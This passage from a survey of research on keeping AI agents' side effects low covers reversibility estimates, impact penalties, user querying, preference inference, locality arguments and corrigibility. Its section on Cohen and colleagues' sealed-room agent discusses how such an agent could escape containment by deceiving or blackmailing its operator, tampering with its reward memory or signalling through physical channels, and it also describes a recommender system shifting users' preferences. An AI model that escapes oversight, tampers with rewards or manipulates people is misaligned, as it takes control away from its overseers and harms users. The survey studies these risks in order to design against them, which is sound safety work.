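where φ_π is the true probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy π. An estimate of 0.02 therefore means that the agent has at most a 4% chance of going back. But an agent may fail to go back because it never tries. To cover other policies, the proof assumes that the agent takes every action with a probability of at least ρ. An action that some policy can certainly undo in K steps then has an estimate of at least ρ^K/2. With ρ at 0.05 and K at 3, this is about 0.00006. One push in the puzzle game Sokoban takes at least 17 moves to undo, which lowers the guarantee to less than 10⁻²². In practice the estimates were accurate in Sokoban, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

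Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate in two ways. The first subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for steps that look irreversible. In a grid called Turf, the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses about 0.1 for each step onto fresh grass, so it learned to follow a stone path. In Sokoban, where a box pushed against a wall can make a level unsolvable, an agent trained with this penalty learned to solve all 1,000 levels in the set.

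The second method rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and draws another from the agent's policy. Because it blocks these actions instead of penalizing them, no task reward can outweigh the restriction. On Turf, with the threshold at 0.2, the agent spoiled no grass during training, though it learned more slowly. However, the network had learned about grass from the recorded steps of a random agent, which spoiled some grass in the process. Too low a threshold lets some irreversible actions through, and too high a threshold stops the agent from learning the task.

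The method also has no baseline, so it can't separate the agent's effects from everything else that changes. If a calendar were visible in the room, the network could put any two days in order and would classify the passing of midnight as an irreversible action. Fixed habits cause a similar error. If the agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, walking to the hall looks irreversible. To avoid this, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent continuing to learn and acting somewhat randomly.

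Later researchers also estimated reversibility, but changed how they estimated it or what they used it for. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a similar classifier to check whether an agent has entered a state it can't leave unaided. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using a single threshold for every situation and a fixed time window, which can miss slow ways back. It estimates reversibility from whether the agent actually returned within K steps, and adds a way to roll the agent back. A fixed window is not always a problem, since Grinsztajn and colleagues found no difference in Sokoban between windows of 15 and 120 steps.

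### Baseline, measure and weight

In their 2021 survey, Lindner and colleagues concluded that there was still no reliable way to choose any of the three parts of an impact penalty. The baseline still suffered from unsafe inaction, offsetting and chaos, and they expected chaos to become a bigger problem as agents get better at prediction. Making the agent worse at prediction would not solve this, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them. They were less worried about rare actions such as firing a weapon, since an agent can do most jobs without them.

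Their example of a bad deviation measure is an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces 1 kg of poison, another produces 3 kg of oxygen, and both earn 10 points of production. If the penalty is λ points per kilogram, the AI scores 10 − λ with the first and 10 − 3λ with the second. It chooses the poison at any λ between 0 and 10, and shuts down the plant above 10. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. A designer can give poison more weight than oxygen, but then needs a list of bad effects again.

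To choose λ, a designer could decide how much total impact is acceptable and use the λ at which the best penalised policy stays just within that limit. This makes λ easier to interpret, but the right value still depends on the task. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley judged a λ of 1 a good compromise on static levels, but the same penalty ruined navigation even at a λ of 0.1. Turner and colleagues had more success with AUP. They tuned λ on one task, and the same value gave usable agents on the other three.

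Lindner and colleagues also suggested that when an action has both a high task reward and a high penalty, the agent could ask its designer whether the effect is acceptable instead of relying on the trade-off set by λ.

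## Asking people and protecting other agents' plans (2018–2023)

Choosing which questions to ask a user is itself a planning problem. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh solved a version of it in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, with an agent that doesn't score impact. The agent describes its surroundings by features, such as whether each door is open and whether each carpet is clean, and sorts them into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones, such as the condition of a vase the user has warned it about. It treats the third group, unknown features, as locked until the user says otherwise.

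This method is a form of scope, and the agent's question serves the same purpose as the approval prompts in later software products. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty weight, and a cooking agent can still break eggs to make an omelette because the user can mark them as free to change.

### Which features to ask about

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The others involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box. To find out which features matter, the robot first plans as if it could change every unknown feature. It then locks whatever that plan would change and plans again, repeating this until no new features turn up. One box and one door never appear in these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

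The robot may interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k features. Let u(q, c) be the value of the robot's best safe plan after it asks about the features in q, if the user would in fact allow changes to those in c. The robot can use only features that are in both sets. The maximum regret of question q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [ u(q′, c) − u(q, c) ]

where q′ is any other question of the same size. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

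Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and knows a safe route of 12 steps. Crossing a carpet would shorten the route to 4 steps, and moving a box would shorten it to 7. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind either action, and it can ask about only one.

| What the user would allow | Value after asking about the carpet | Value after asking about the box |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −12 | −12 |
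| Only the carpet | −4 | −12 |
| Only the box | −12 | −7 |
| Both | −4 | −7 |

If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would only allow it to move the box, and it scores 5 points less than if it had asked about the box. If it asks about the box, it could score 8 points less than if it had asked about the carpet, so it asks about the carpet. If the answer is no, it walks the 12 steps, even though the user might have been happy for it to move the box.

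This rule does not account for how likely each answer is. If users allow the robot to dirty the carpet 30% of the time and to move the box 90% of the time, asking about the carpet saves 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 steps on average, and asking about the box saves 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Limiting the question to one feature also rules out some routes. If the robot had to move the box and open a door to take the 7-step route, permission to do only one of these would not let it take that route.

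Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places, over 1,500 trials. It always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and took less time than checking every possible question. It also beat a greedy method that builds the question step by step, most clearly when the robot could ask about four out of ten carpets that mattered. The trials couldn't measure damage, because the robot never steps on a carpet without permission.

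The guarantee assumes that the robot has a complete model of its environment and that the model's features cover everything the user cares about. The robot can't ask about a scratch on the floor if its model has no feature for scratches. The experiment also gave the robot a safe fallback route. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, doesn't assume that a safe route is available, and tries to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

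### Inferring preferences from an intact vase

Questions take up people's time, and a robot can work out some of the answers by looking around. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that a home already reflects what its owners want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice has been living in a room for some time before the robot arrives. If a vase in an awkward place is still whole, she has probably been walking round it.

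The algorithm assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights θ. Alice took T steps before the robot first saw the room in state s₀. The probability of finding the room like this is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over every history τ of T steps that ends in s₀. The robot looks for the θ that best explains s₀. In this model, Alice acts almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better than the rest. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and its own task reward.

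For example, suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have a 1/32 chance of surviving all five crossings. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact should be about 97% sure that she cares.

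The clearest difference from an impact measure came in an environment with a toy train that runs on batteries. There were two batteries when Alice started and one when the robot arrived, and the train was still running. The robot's task rewarded it only for standing at a purple door. Relative reachability penalized using up the last battery, as did a penalty on any departure from the starting state, so under either penalty the robot let the train stop. The robot that had inferred Alice's preferences put the battery in the train and went back to the door. It had also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because that dislike would have left the room in almost the same state as a wish to keep the train running.

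The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would take. The vase would survive whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did, and the robot walked through it. The robot avoided this vase under both penalties. It also did better with the original method when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered some routes on which she could have broken the vase.

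In another test, the task reward was zero. The robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples, and went to harvest more. Shah and colleagues counted this as a success but doubted that it is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given. Nobody had asked for apples, so the robot may already have exceeded its scope under the definition of that term.

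The method requires an accurate model of how the environment works and relies on features chosen by hand. It also needs a good estimate of T. If the robot assumes that Alice had 100 steps to pick apples and she picked only two, it infers that she doesn't much want them. The method can also learn only about things that people have influenced. For instance, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the robot would not infer this because they didn't put it there.

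Later work relaxed some of these requirements. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as if people had chosen it from all possible states, so a carpet without footprints suggests that they don't want it walked on. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-made features with learned ones and trained models to work backwards from a state to the actions that led to it. Given a single state, its algorithm reproduced a particular skill in a physics simulator. This is evidence that the inference can work outside gridworlds, but reproducing a skill doesn't test whether an agent avoids side effects such as breaking a vase.

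### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want something else done in the same place later. A robot that breaks the vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their agent therefore earns an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

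r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

Each future task i requires the agent to reach a goal state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes next. V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that goal from state s. The weight β sets how much future tasks count. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends. Before that, it is 1 − γ, the assumed chance that the current task stops at any given step.

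On its own, this reward leads to interference. Suppose two future tasks are equally likely, one that needs the dish of sushi on the conveyor belt and one that doesn't, and distance hardly matters. If the agent takes the dish before the diner can eat it, both tasks stay possible and the extra reward is β. If it leaves the dish alone, only the task that doesn't need the dish stays possible, and the reward is β/2.

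To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. A future task counts only when both agents have reached its goal, so V_i becomes the expected value of γ^max(N, N′), where N′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. The diner has eaten the sushi in the second agent's world, so the sushi task has zero value whatever the first agent does. The extra reward is β/2 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to take the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes every incentive to interfere in a deterministic world, but the proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events.

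In the sushi environment, the agent interfered in every episode without a baseline and never with one. When a small neural network estimated the values, adding the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 acts of interference per episode to 0.05. A harder test used a version of Sokoban in which coins vanish when the agent collects them, which makes the task itself irreversible. Because collecting a coin already forfeited the reward for reversibility, an agent rewarded only for reversibility had no further incentive to avoid side effects, and it caused three per episode in the version with three boxes. The future-task agent with the neural network caused about one. The exact method caused none in the two-box version but ran out of memory in the larger one.

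The researchers set β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. Unlike in the earlier tests of relative reachability, a real designer could choose the value this way, because anyone can check whether a task is finished.

In a deterministic world, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start. It adds a formal definition of interference and a natural place, F, to include information about people. In the experiments, F was uniform over all states, so it contained no such information. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning F from human feedback. They took the baseline policy as given.

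### Counting other people's rewards

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method all measure what the agent itself can still do. If a tall robot puts a cup on a high shelf, a shorter person can no longer use the cup, but none of these methods would penalise the robot much because it can still reach the cup. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues use a similar case to argue that an agent should consider other agents' abilities as well as its own.

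Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did this for reinforcement learning. Their agent receives α₁ times its own reward at every step. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the total reward that others could expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to theirs. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else's reward.

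In one experiment, two agents must each build a box in a factory with a single key. They act at the same time, so the first agent receives α₂ times the second agent's rewards as they occur, with α₁ fixed at 1.

| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
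| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. The first agent loses 8 points by waiting and the second gains 8, so the first agent waits only if it cares more about the other's reward than about its own.

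A larger coefficient can create new side effects. In another example, the shortest path to an exit runs through somebody's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent goes around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that nobody asked for. The fence keeps out a third agent, which is worse off because it has to take the long way too. Preventing the third agent's trespass is worth 10 × 20 = 200 points to the first agent, more than the 50 it gives up.

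Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that discourages harm without rewarding help. It replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), so the agent gains nothing by making others better off than they were in the starting state s₀. In a test where several agents wanted to play with a doll, the acting agent moved the doll closer to most of them under the original formula, while under this version it left the doll in place because moving it would have made things worse for one of them.

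All these formulas assume that the designer can supply the value functions or rewards of everyone affected, and the paper gives no method for obtaining realistic ones. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, so the same α₂ would mean something quite different if the second agent's points were worth a hundred times as much. If finishing brings a large penalty for harm to others, the agent may prefer never to finish. The paper proves that the agent will finish when every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting, but it doesn't prove this for other cases.

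### Plans that leave other goals open

Klassen and colleagues applied the idea to symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that makes certain statements true. Here the designer doesn't need to supply rewards, only a list H of goals that other agents might have. The score of a plan π is

Σ w(G, i) · I(agent i can no longer achieve G after π)

where the sum runs over the pairs of goal G and agent i in H, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If every weight w is 1, the score is the number of goals the plan has blocked. If each weight is instead the probability that this agent and goal come next, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to get in the next agent's way.

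In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares, and the truck can clean at most three. The ordinary plan changed 17 facts about the world and blocked all three of the animals' goals. A planner that minimised the number of changed facts changed 13 but still blocked all three goals. The planner that used H blocked only one. Its search took 38 seconds instead of half a second, partly because it had to find plans for the animals too.

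Minimizing the number of changes could even make things worse. In one problem adapted from a standard benchmark, reducing the number of changed facts from six to two blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. This is evidence against treating fewer changes as less harm, but the wider results are weak evidence of how often the method is needed. In seven of the twelve problems, the ordinary plan blocked no goals.

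The planner considers only what others can do straight after the truck finishes, not while it is driving. Someone also has to specify the possible goals. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise note that they constructed theirs by hand, and suggest that a program could learn them from data or take them from a general store of knowledge about human preferences and social norms.

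An agent can also hinder people without moving or breaking anything. If it changes the password to a shared account, the other users are locked out because they don't know the new one. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) describe such changes in what others know or believe as a separate safety problem. They extend an existing reinforcement learning method to avoid some of them in certain cases, and leave the rest as an open problem.

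### How much the designer still has to know

These methods require some of the knowledge of human values that impact measures were meant to do without. A user has to say which features are locked, or a designer has to list other people's goals or estimate their rewards. Krakovna and colleagues similarly objected that the querying method and the method that infers preferences from the state of a room both need a set of features, which adds to the designer's work. They also thought it unclear how well an agent could learn from human oversight alone to avoid side effects, because that depends on how varied the supervised situations are.

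The reply is that the designer needs to know much less than a full reward function would require. The robot looking for the switch is unsure about seven features: three doors, three boxes and a carpet. A full reward function could need a separate number for each of their 128 combinations, but the robot needs at most four yes-or-no answers, as long as permission to change one feature doesn't depend on another. Rough estimates can also be enough. With α₂ at 0.1, the considerate agent would still return the key even if its designer underestimated the second agent's loss almost ninefold. Krakovna and colleagues likewise argued that possible future tasks are simpler to define than side effects, and that a reward for keeping those tasks achievable could be a starting point for learning from people, so that fewer human judgements would be needed.

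This reply works better for wrong estimates than for omissions. The querying agent leaves alone any feature nobody has mentioned, provided the feature is in its model. By contrast, a goal left off a list of goals has no protection. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt unlisted goals even more in order to preserve the listed ones. If the list left out the raccoon, the truck could clean only the beaver's path. A uniform distribution over future tasks leaves nothing out, but like random auxiliary rewards, it gives most of its weight to things nobody cares about.

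## Keeping effects local through limited goals and causal boundaries (2019–2025)

Keeping an agent's effects local avoids the problem of goals that its designer forgets to list. An agent that changes nothing outside its workspace can't spoil plans made elsewhere, even if nobody wrote them down.

### The locality argument

A designer can divide the world into three parts. The inside holds whatever the agent may change freely, such as a private copy of a company's software. The outside holds what the designer wants to protect, such as customers and the work of other teams. The shared interface lies between them, and in this example it might be the main code branch and the production database. If every causal path from the inside to the outside runs through the interface, then an agent that leaves the interface exactly as it would have been without the agent has no effect on the outside.

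The proof is short. If O_t is the state of the outside at time t and B_t the state of the interface, the assumption about paths means that

O_{t+1} = f(O_t, B_t, ε_t)

where ε_t stands for chance events that the agent doesn't influence. The inside does not appear in the formula. The outside starts in the same state whether or not the agent acts, so if the interface is also the same, the outside is the same one step later, and so on for as long as the interface matches.

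The match has to hold at every moment. If an agent unlocks a door for a minute and locks it again, somebody may have walked in. Matching the averages isn't enough. Suppose people forget to lock the door on one random night in ten. An agent that leaves it unlocked equally often, but only when a burglar is nearby, matches that average and still changes what happens.

If the assumption about paths holds, a reviewer can ignore what happens inside the boundary. A coding agent might make 400 edits to its private copy and then ask to merge one result into the main branch, and only the merge needs checking. Prediction is also easier because it only has to cover how a few shared resources would have looked, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty needed probabilities for stock exchanges and air pressure. Chaotic consequences can't reach the outside through an interface that hasn't changed.

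But almost every useful job changes the interface somewhere, because the result has to reach somebody, and the argument can't establish whether that change is good. It also doesn't protect things on the inside, such as a vase in the robot's room.

The assumption about paths can fail in ordinary ways. The private copy may contain a working password for the live database, which would let a routine test alter real records. Free space on a shared disk is also part of the interface, though easy to overlook, because an agent that fills the disk stops its colleagues' work without touching any of their files. A person who reads the agent's output is another path, since even a report that never leaves the screen can change what its reader does next.

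Even if the map includes every path, the agent may wrongly predict how the interface would have looked had it not acted. Suppose the agent edits a shared table in the morning, a colleague updates the table at noon, and the agent restores the old version at one o'clock. The restoration erases the colleague's update.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, developed a way to identify which variables an agent might have an incentive to control, and which therefore need guarding. The method requires only a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what influences what, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. In the later version of this result, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to the reward.

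This differs from the condition in the locality argument. An agent can affect a variable if a path leads from its decision to that variable, but it can gain by doing so only if the path continues to the reward. The two formal designs below remove the gain but leave some of the effects.

### An agent whose rewards end before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can influence the outside world only through a person leaving a room. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent acts in episodes of m steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

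At step j of episode i, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[ r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,m−1) ]

The sum includes rewards only up to the end of the current episode, and the agent has already received all of them by the time the operator can carry anything outside.

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step in episodes of 100 steps. With 40 steps left, the agent could trick the operator into leaving and rigging the computer so that every step in later episodes earns 1. An agent maximizing reward over the next 1,000 episodes would give up the 24 points left in this one to gain 40,000 more than honest work would earn later. The agent in the sealed room would lose the 24 points and gain nothing, so it keeps working.

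Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent must also believe this, and it has to learn its beliefs from experience. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell. The agent might think its reward is whatever number the cell holds, which somebody could alter after the door opens. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true one.

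The remedy favours theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells for this gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. While the door is closed, an accurate theory can treat the outside as frozen and compute later what happened there. A theory in which outside events determine the current rewards must also track the outside during the episode. If that takes 20 extra cells and β is 0.5, the theory starts with about a millionth of the accurate theory's weight.

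Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles permanently on theories in which outside events can't affect its current rewards. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate theory in which outside events can affect those rewards needs more memory than the true theory. As evidence, they compared neural networks that other people had trained for ten simulated control tasks, and found that networks for larger environments tended to be wider. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak, since two of the tasks have 24-dimensional states, yet the network for one is four times as wide as the network for the other.

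The theorem also applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that well before the agent knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there, it would learn that an open door ends its rewards. Nobody can build the agent as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

It is hard to close every path out of the room. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage to block radio waves. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues rate the risk to the operator as much lower than a coal miner's.

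They worry most about vibrations through the solid support that holds up the glass box, which they would damp and then mask with random noise. They even consider that the operator could send a signal by moving around and blocking neutrinos, though a human body stops only about one every few years. The list is thorough, but they still have to assume that physics offers no other channels.

These methods still leave the operator as a large channel for side effects. The agent has no stake in the outside world, so it has no reason to attack or protect it. Suppose the operator asks for a cheap cleaning fluid and rewards whichever formula sounds best. If the fluid gives off poisonous fumes and nobody in the room notices, the operator will carry a harmful formula into the outside world.

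Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing and will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. They consider this tolerable because people can find a faulty answer, learn from it and ask better questions. They suggest asking the agent in its next episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This approach works when people survive the mistake and notice it.

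They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That protects an operator who knows about the threat, but not one who carries out an instruction without recognising that it is harmful.

### Removing the incentive to use something

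An agent confined to a sealed room cannot do most jobs. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the agent act outside one but remove its incentive to pursue its goal by influencing particular variables. They call these variables delicate because it is hard to write a reward for them and deliberately influencing them easily causes harm. For example, a designer may have no acceptable way to rank political beliefs in a reward, but still want to stop a recommendation system from changing users' beliefs to get more clicks.

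Let Z stand for the delicate variables and U for the total reward. An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z_a is the course that the delicate variables take after a. The path-specific agent maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where ā is a default action. It evaluates each action as if the delicate variables would develop the way they do after the default. Any reward it could gain by changing them drops out of the calculation.

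In the paper's example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The delicate variable is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push the person | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

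An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. In that plan, the short way earns nothing even after a push, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent observes this and takes the short way. The method lets the agent respond to changes in a delicate variable without giving it a reason to cause them.

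The design avoids some faults of impact penalties. If the agent gains nothing from any particular value of Z, it has no reason to stop other people from changing Z, so it would have no incentive to interfere with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. But it also has no incentive to protect the dish, so in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld it would be indifferent between pushing the dish off the belt and walking around it.

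The method does not protect the vase in the robot's way. The robot earns its reward by reaching the other side, and it would take the same route if the vase weren't there. Breaking the vase doesn't help it get there, so removing the incentive to use the vase doesn't change the robot's behavior. The method prevents an agent from exploiting delicate things, but many side effects don't involve exploitation.

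Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method is safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that behaviour with no motive to change them seldom does harm. They compare this to a website that makes users type out a command before deleting a project, which prevents accidents but won't stop somebody who wants the project gone. Their method suits systems like this, which are robust to accidents but not to deliberate interference.

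Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal when they clicked on an article, and more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as fair to pursue. They tried three versions of the default: the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, a simple rule for how tastes usually develop, and the preferences users had at the start. Averaged over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

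Preferences still drifted even when the system recommended articles at random, because the simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. Accurate recommendations speed up this drift, without any intention to manipulate, because they show people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the article that most interests someone with a given outlook would also radicalise them. A system that only tried to pick interesting articles would then systematically radicalise its users.

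The designer also has to draw the causal graph, decide which variables are delicate and choose the default. Beyond a single step, the designer can't determine the effects along the chosen paths from experiments alone, and needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable, though one example can prove that it is unstable.

### The cook in a shared kitchen

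In January 2025, alignment researchers suggested that the kind of goal an agent has might make it restrained, without anyone setting a boundary. They contrasted final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, with subgoals, which it pursues only because they serve something else.

A cook whose final goal is a single cake cares about nothing else, and might as well leave the oven ruined once the cake is done. A restaurant cook bakes the same cake as a subgoal of keeping the restaurant in business, so ruining the oven would defeat the purpose of baking the cake. This cook doesn't know what later customers will order, so the safest course is to keep the whole kitchen usable. Other cooks work there too, which is a reason to put things back where they will look for them and to tell them about anything out of place.

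Suppose a cook baking a cake can save two minutes by taking the last clean pans, which would delay three colleagues by four minutes each. The cook would take the pans if the cake were a final goal, but would leave them if it were a subgoal of the restaurant's work, because the restaurant would lose ten minutes overall.

The argument reverses the usual worry about instrumental convergence. An agent with a selfish final goal has a reason to grab money, clean pans and counter space, but an agent pursuing a subgoal has a reason to keep them available to everyone who shares the larger goal. Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks and Klassen and colleagues' lists of other agents' goals have a similar effect, but the designer supplies those tasks or goals, whereas in this argument they follow from the cook's reason for baking.

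This restraint extends only as far as the larger goal it serves. A cook devoted to the restaurant may be willing to harm a competitor across the street. The proposal therefore also imagines an agent with no final goal, whose highest goals all behave like subgoals and which avoids obstructing anything useful for many purposes. Nobody has worked out the mathematics of such an agent or trained one, so the idea remains a research programme. It also depends on different people's projects needing much the same resources.

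### Check the goal, or confine the action

Discussion of the proposal distinguished two ways for an agent to avoid undermining its final goal. The agent can check each action against that goal before acting, or it can make only local, reversible changes, on the assumption that these rarely do lasting damage.

| | Check against the final goal | Keep changes local and reversible |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must predict | Every consequence that matters to the goal, however distant | What the action changes nearby, and whether anyone can undo it |
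| Does it need a known final goal? | Yes | No, but somebody must define "local" and "reversible" |
| Several actions at once | It must check combinations | It can check actions separately if they share no resources |
| Typical failure | A wrong goal or a wrong forecast approves the damage | Damage spreads unseen, or the rule forbids necessary work |

The number of joint plans grows quickly with the number of agents. If 20 kitchen robots each choose among five actions, there are about 95 trillion joint plans to compare with the final goal, but checking that each action stays local takes only 100 tests. However, a strict reversibility rule would stop the robots from cooking, because it forbids steps that can't be undone, such as breaking an egg, which a check against the goal would allow.

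A system of internal prices lies between the two. One planner could put a price on pans, ovens and counter space, and each robot would use them only where the benefit exceeded the price. In standard economic models, an efficient allocation corresponds to such a set of prices, provided that more of a good is never worse and nobody's demand depends on what others have. These prices resemble an impact penalty with a separate weight for each resource, and both leave out effects that nobody has noticed. Damage to the restaurant's reputation, for instance, depends on how thousands of people react, so an agent might do better to be cautious than to try to calculate it.

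The main objection to confinement is that constraints tend either to let a clever agent get around them or to stop ordinary work, depending on how loosely a term like "reversible" is defined. The alternative is for the agent to stop and ask when an action is unusually irreversible, but this requires someone to ask. An agent with no final goal and no person in charge may get stuck.

### Low impact as part of accepting correction

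Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They define a formal variant for shutdown instructions and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

On a broader account of corrigibility, low impact needs no separate formula, because an agent that wants people to be able to correct its mistakes will avoid mistakes they can't correct. Suppose a household robot finds papers on the floor while tidying. It stacks them on a shelf rather than shredding them, because stacking is easy to undo if the owner objects, and it mentions where they are. If it finds a bath about to overflow, it turns off the tap, because the owner can turn the tap back on but can't undo a flood. On this account,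 acting can be more cautious than doing nothing, whereas a penalty with the no-op as its baseline always treats doing nothing as the cautious choice.

The same reasoning limits the size of a plan. A robot asked to print invitations wouldn't set up a printing plant, because a large project has more consequences for the owner to find and undo. If it had been printing for hours, it would stop and ask whether it had misunderstood the request.

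But low impact is only a default here, and an informed order overrides it. If the owner understands that a step is permanent and still wants it, the agent warns them and complies, even if this hurts a third party. Corrigibility therefore protects the owner's control over side effects but does much less to protect other people. An agent focused on its immediate task can also miss slow changes. Answering one letter for its owner changes almost nothing, but if a robot answers every letter for a year, the owner may lose touch with their own affairs.

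### Three assumptions

The case for keeping an agent's effects local depends on a bounded goal, adequate prediction and effects that really do stay local.

A bounded goal has a limit on what counts towards it, such as the end of an episode or the completion of one errand. Without such a limit, the agent can gain by crossing the boundary meant to contain it. If the agent in the sealed room cared about later episodes, the operator would be its most valuable tool, and it would have reason to search for paths through the walls. The designers would then have to find every path before the agent did. Limiting how much the agent produces isn't always enough, because an agent rewarded for its probability of success can keep using resources to raise that probability, even from 99.9%.

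An agent with a modest goal can still do damage by accident if it predicts the effects of its actions wrongly. For example, it might mistake the production database for a test copy and clear it, believing that it is working inside its boundary. A wrong theory of its own rewards can also lead it to pursue ambitious goals again, which is why Cohen and colleagues had to deal with the memory cell. A reviewer at the interface can catch such an error only by knowing something the agent doesn't, such as which database is live.

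If an agent's effects don't stay local, limited goals and foresight aren't enough to prevent harm. The recommendation system changed its users' preferences even after Farquhar and colleagues had removed its incentive to do so. An agent that foresees the damage won't prevent it unless its goal or instructions give it a reason to. Small effects can also add up across agents. If 300 agents each take 0.5% of a shared server's capacity, each agent's use is negligible, but together they demand 150% of that capacity. The limit then has to apply to their total use, which checks on individual agents don't measure.

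## Permission rules and approval for agents that use tools (2023–2026)

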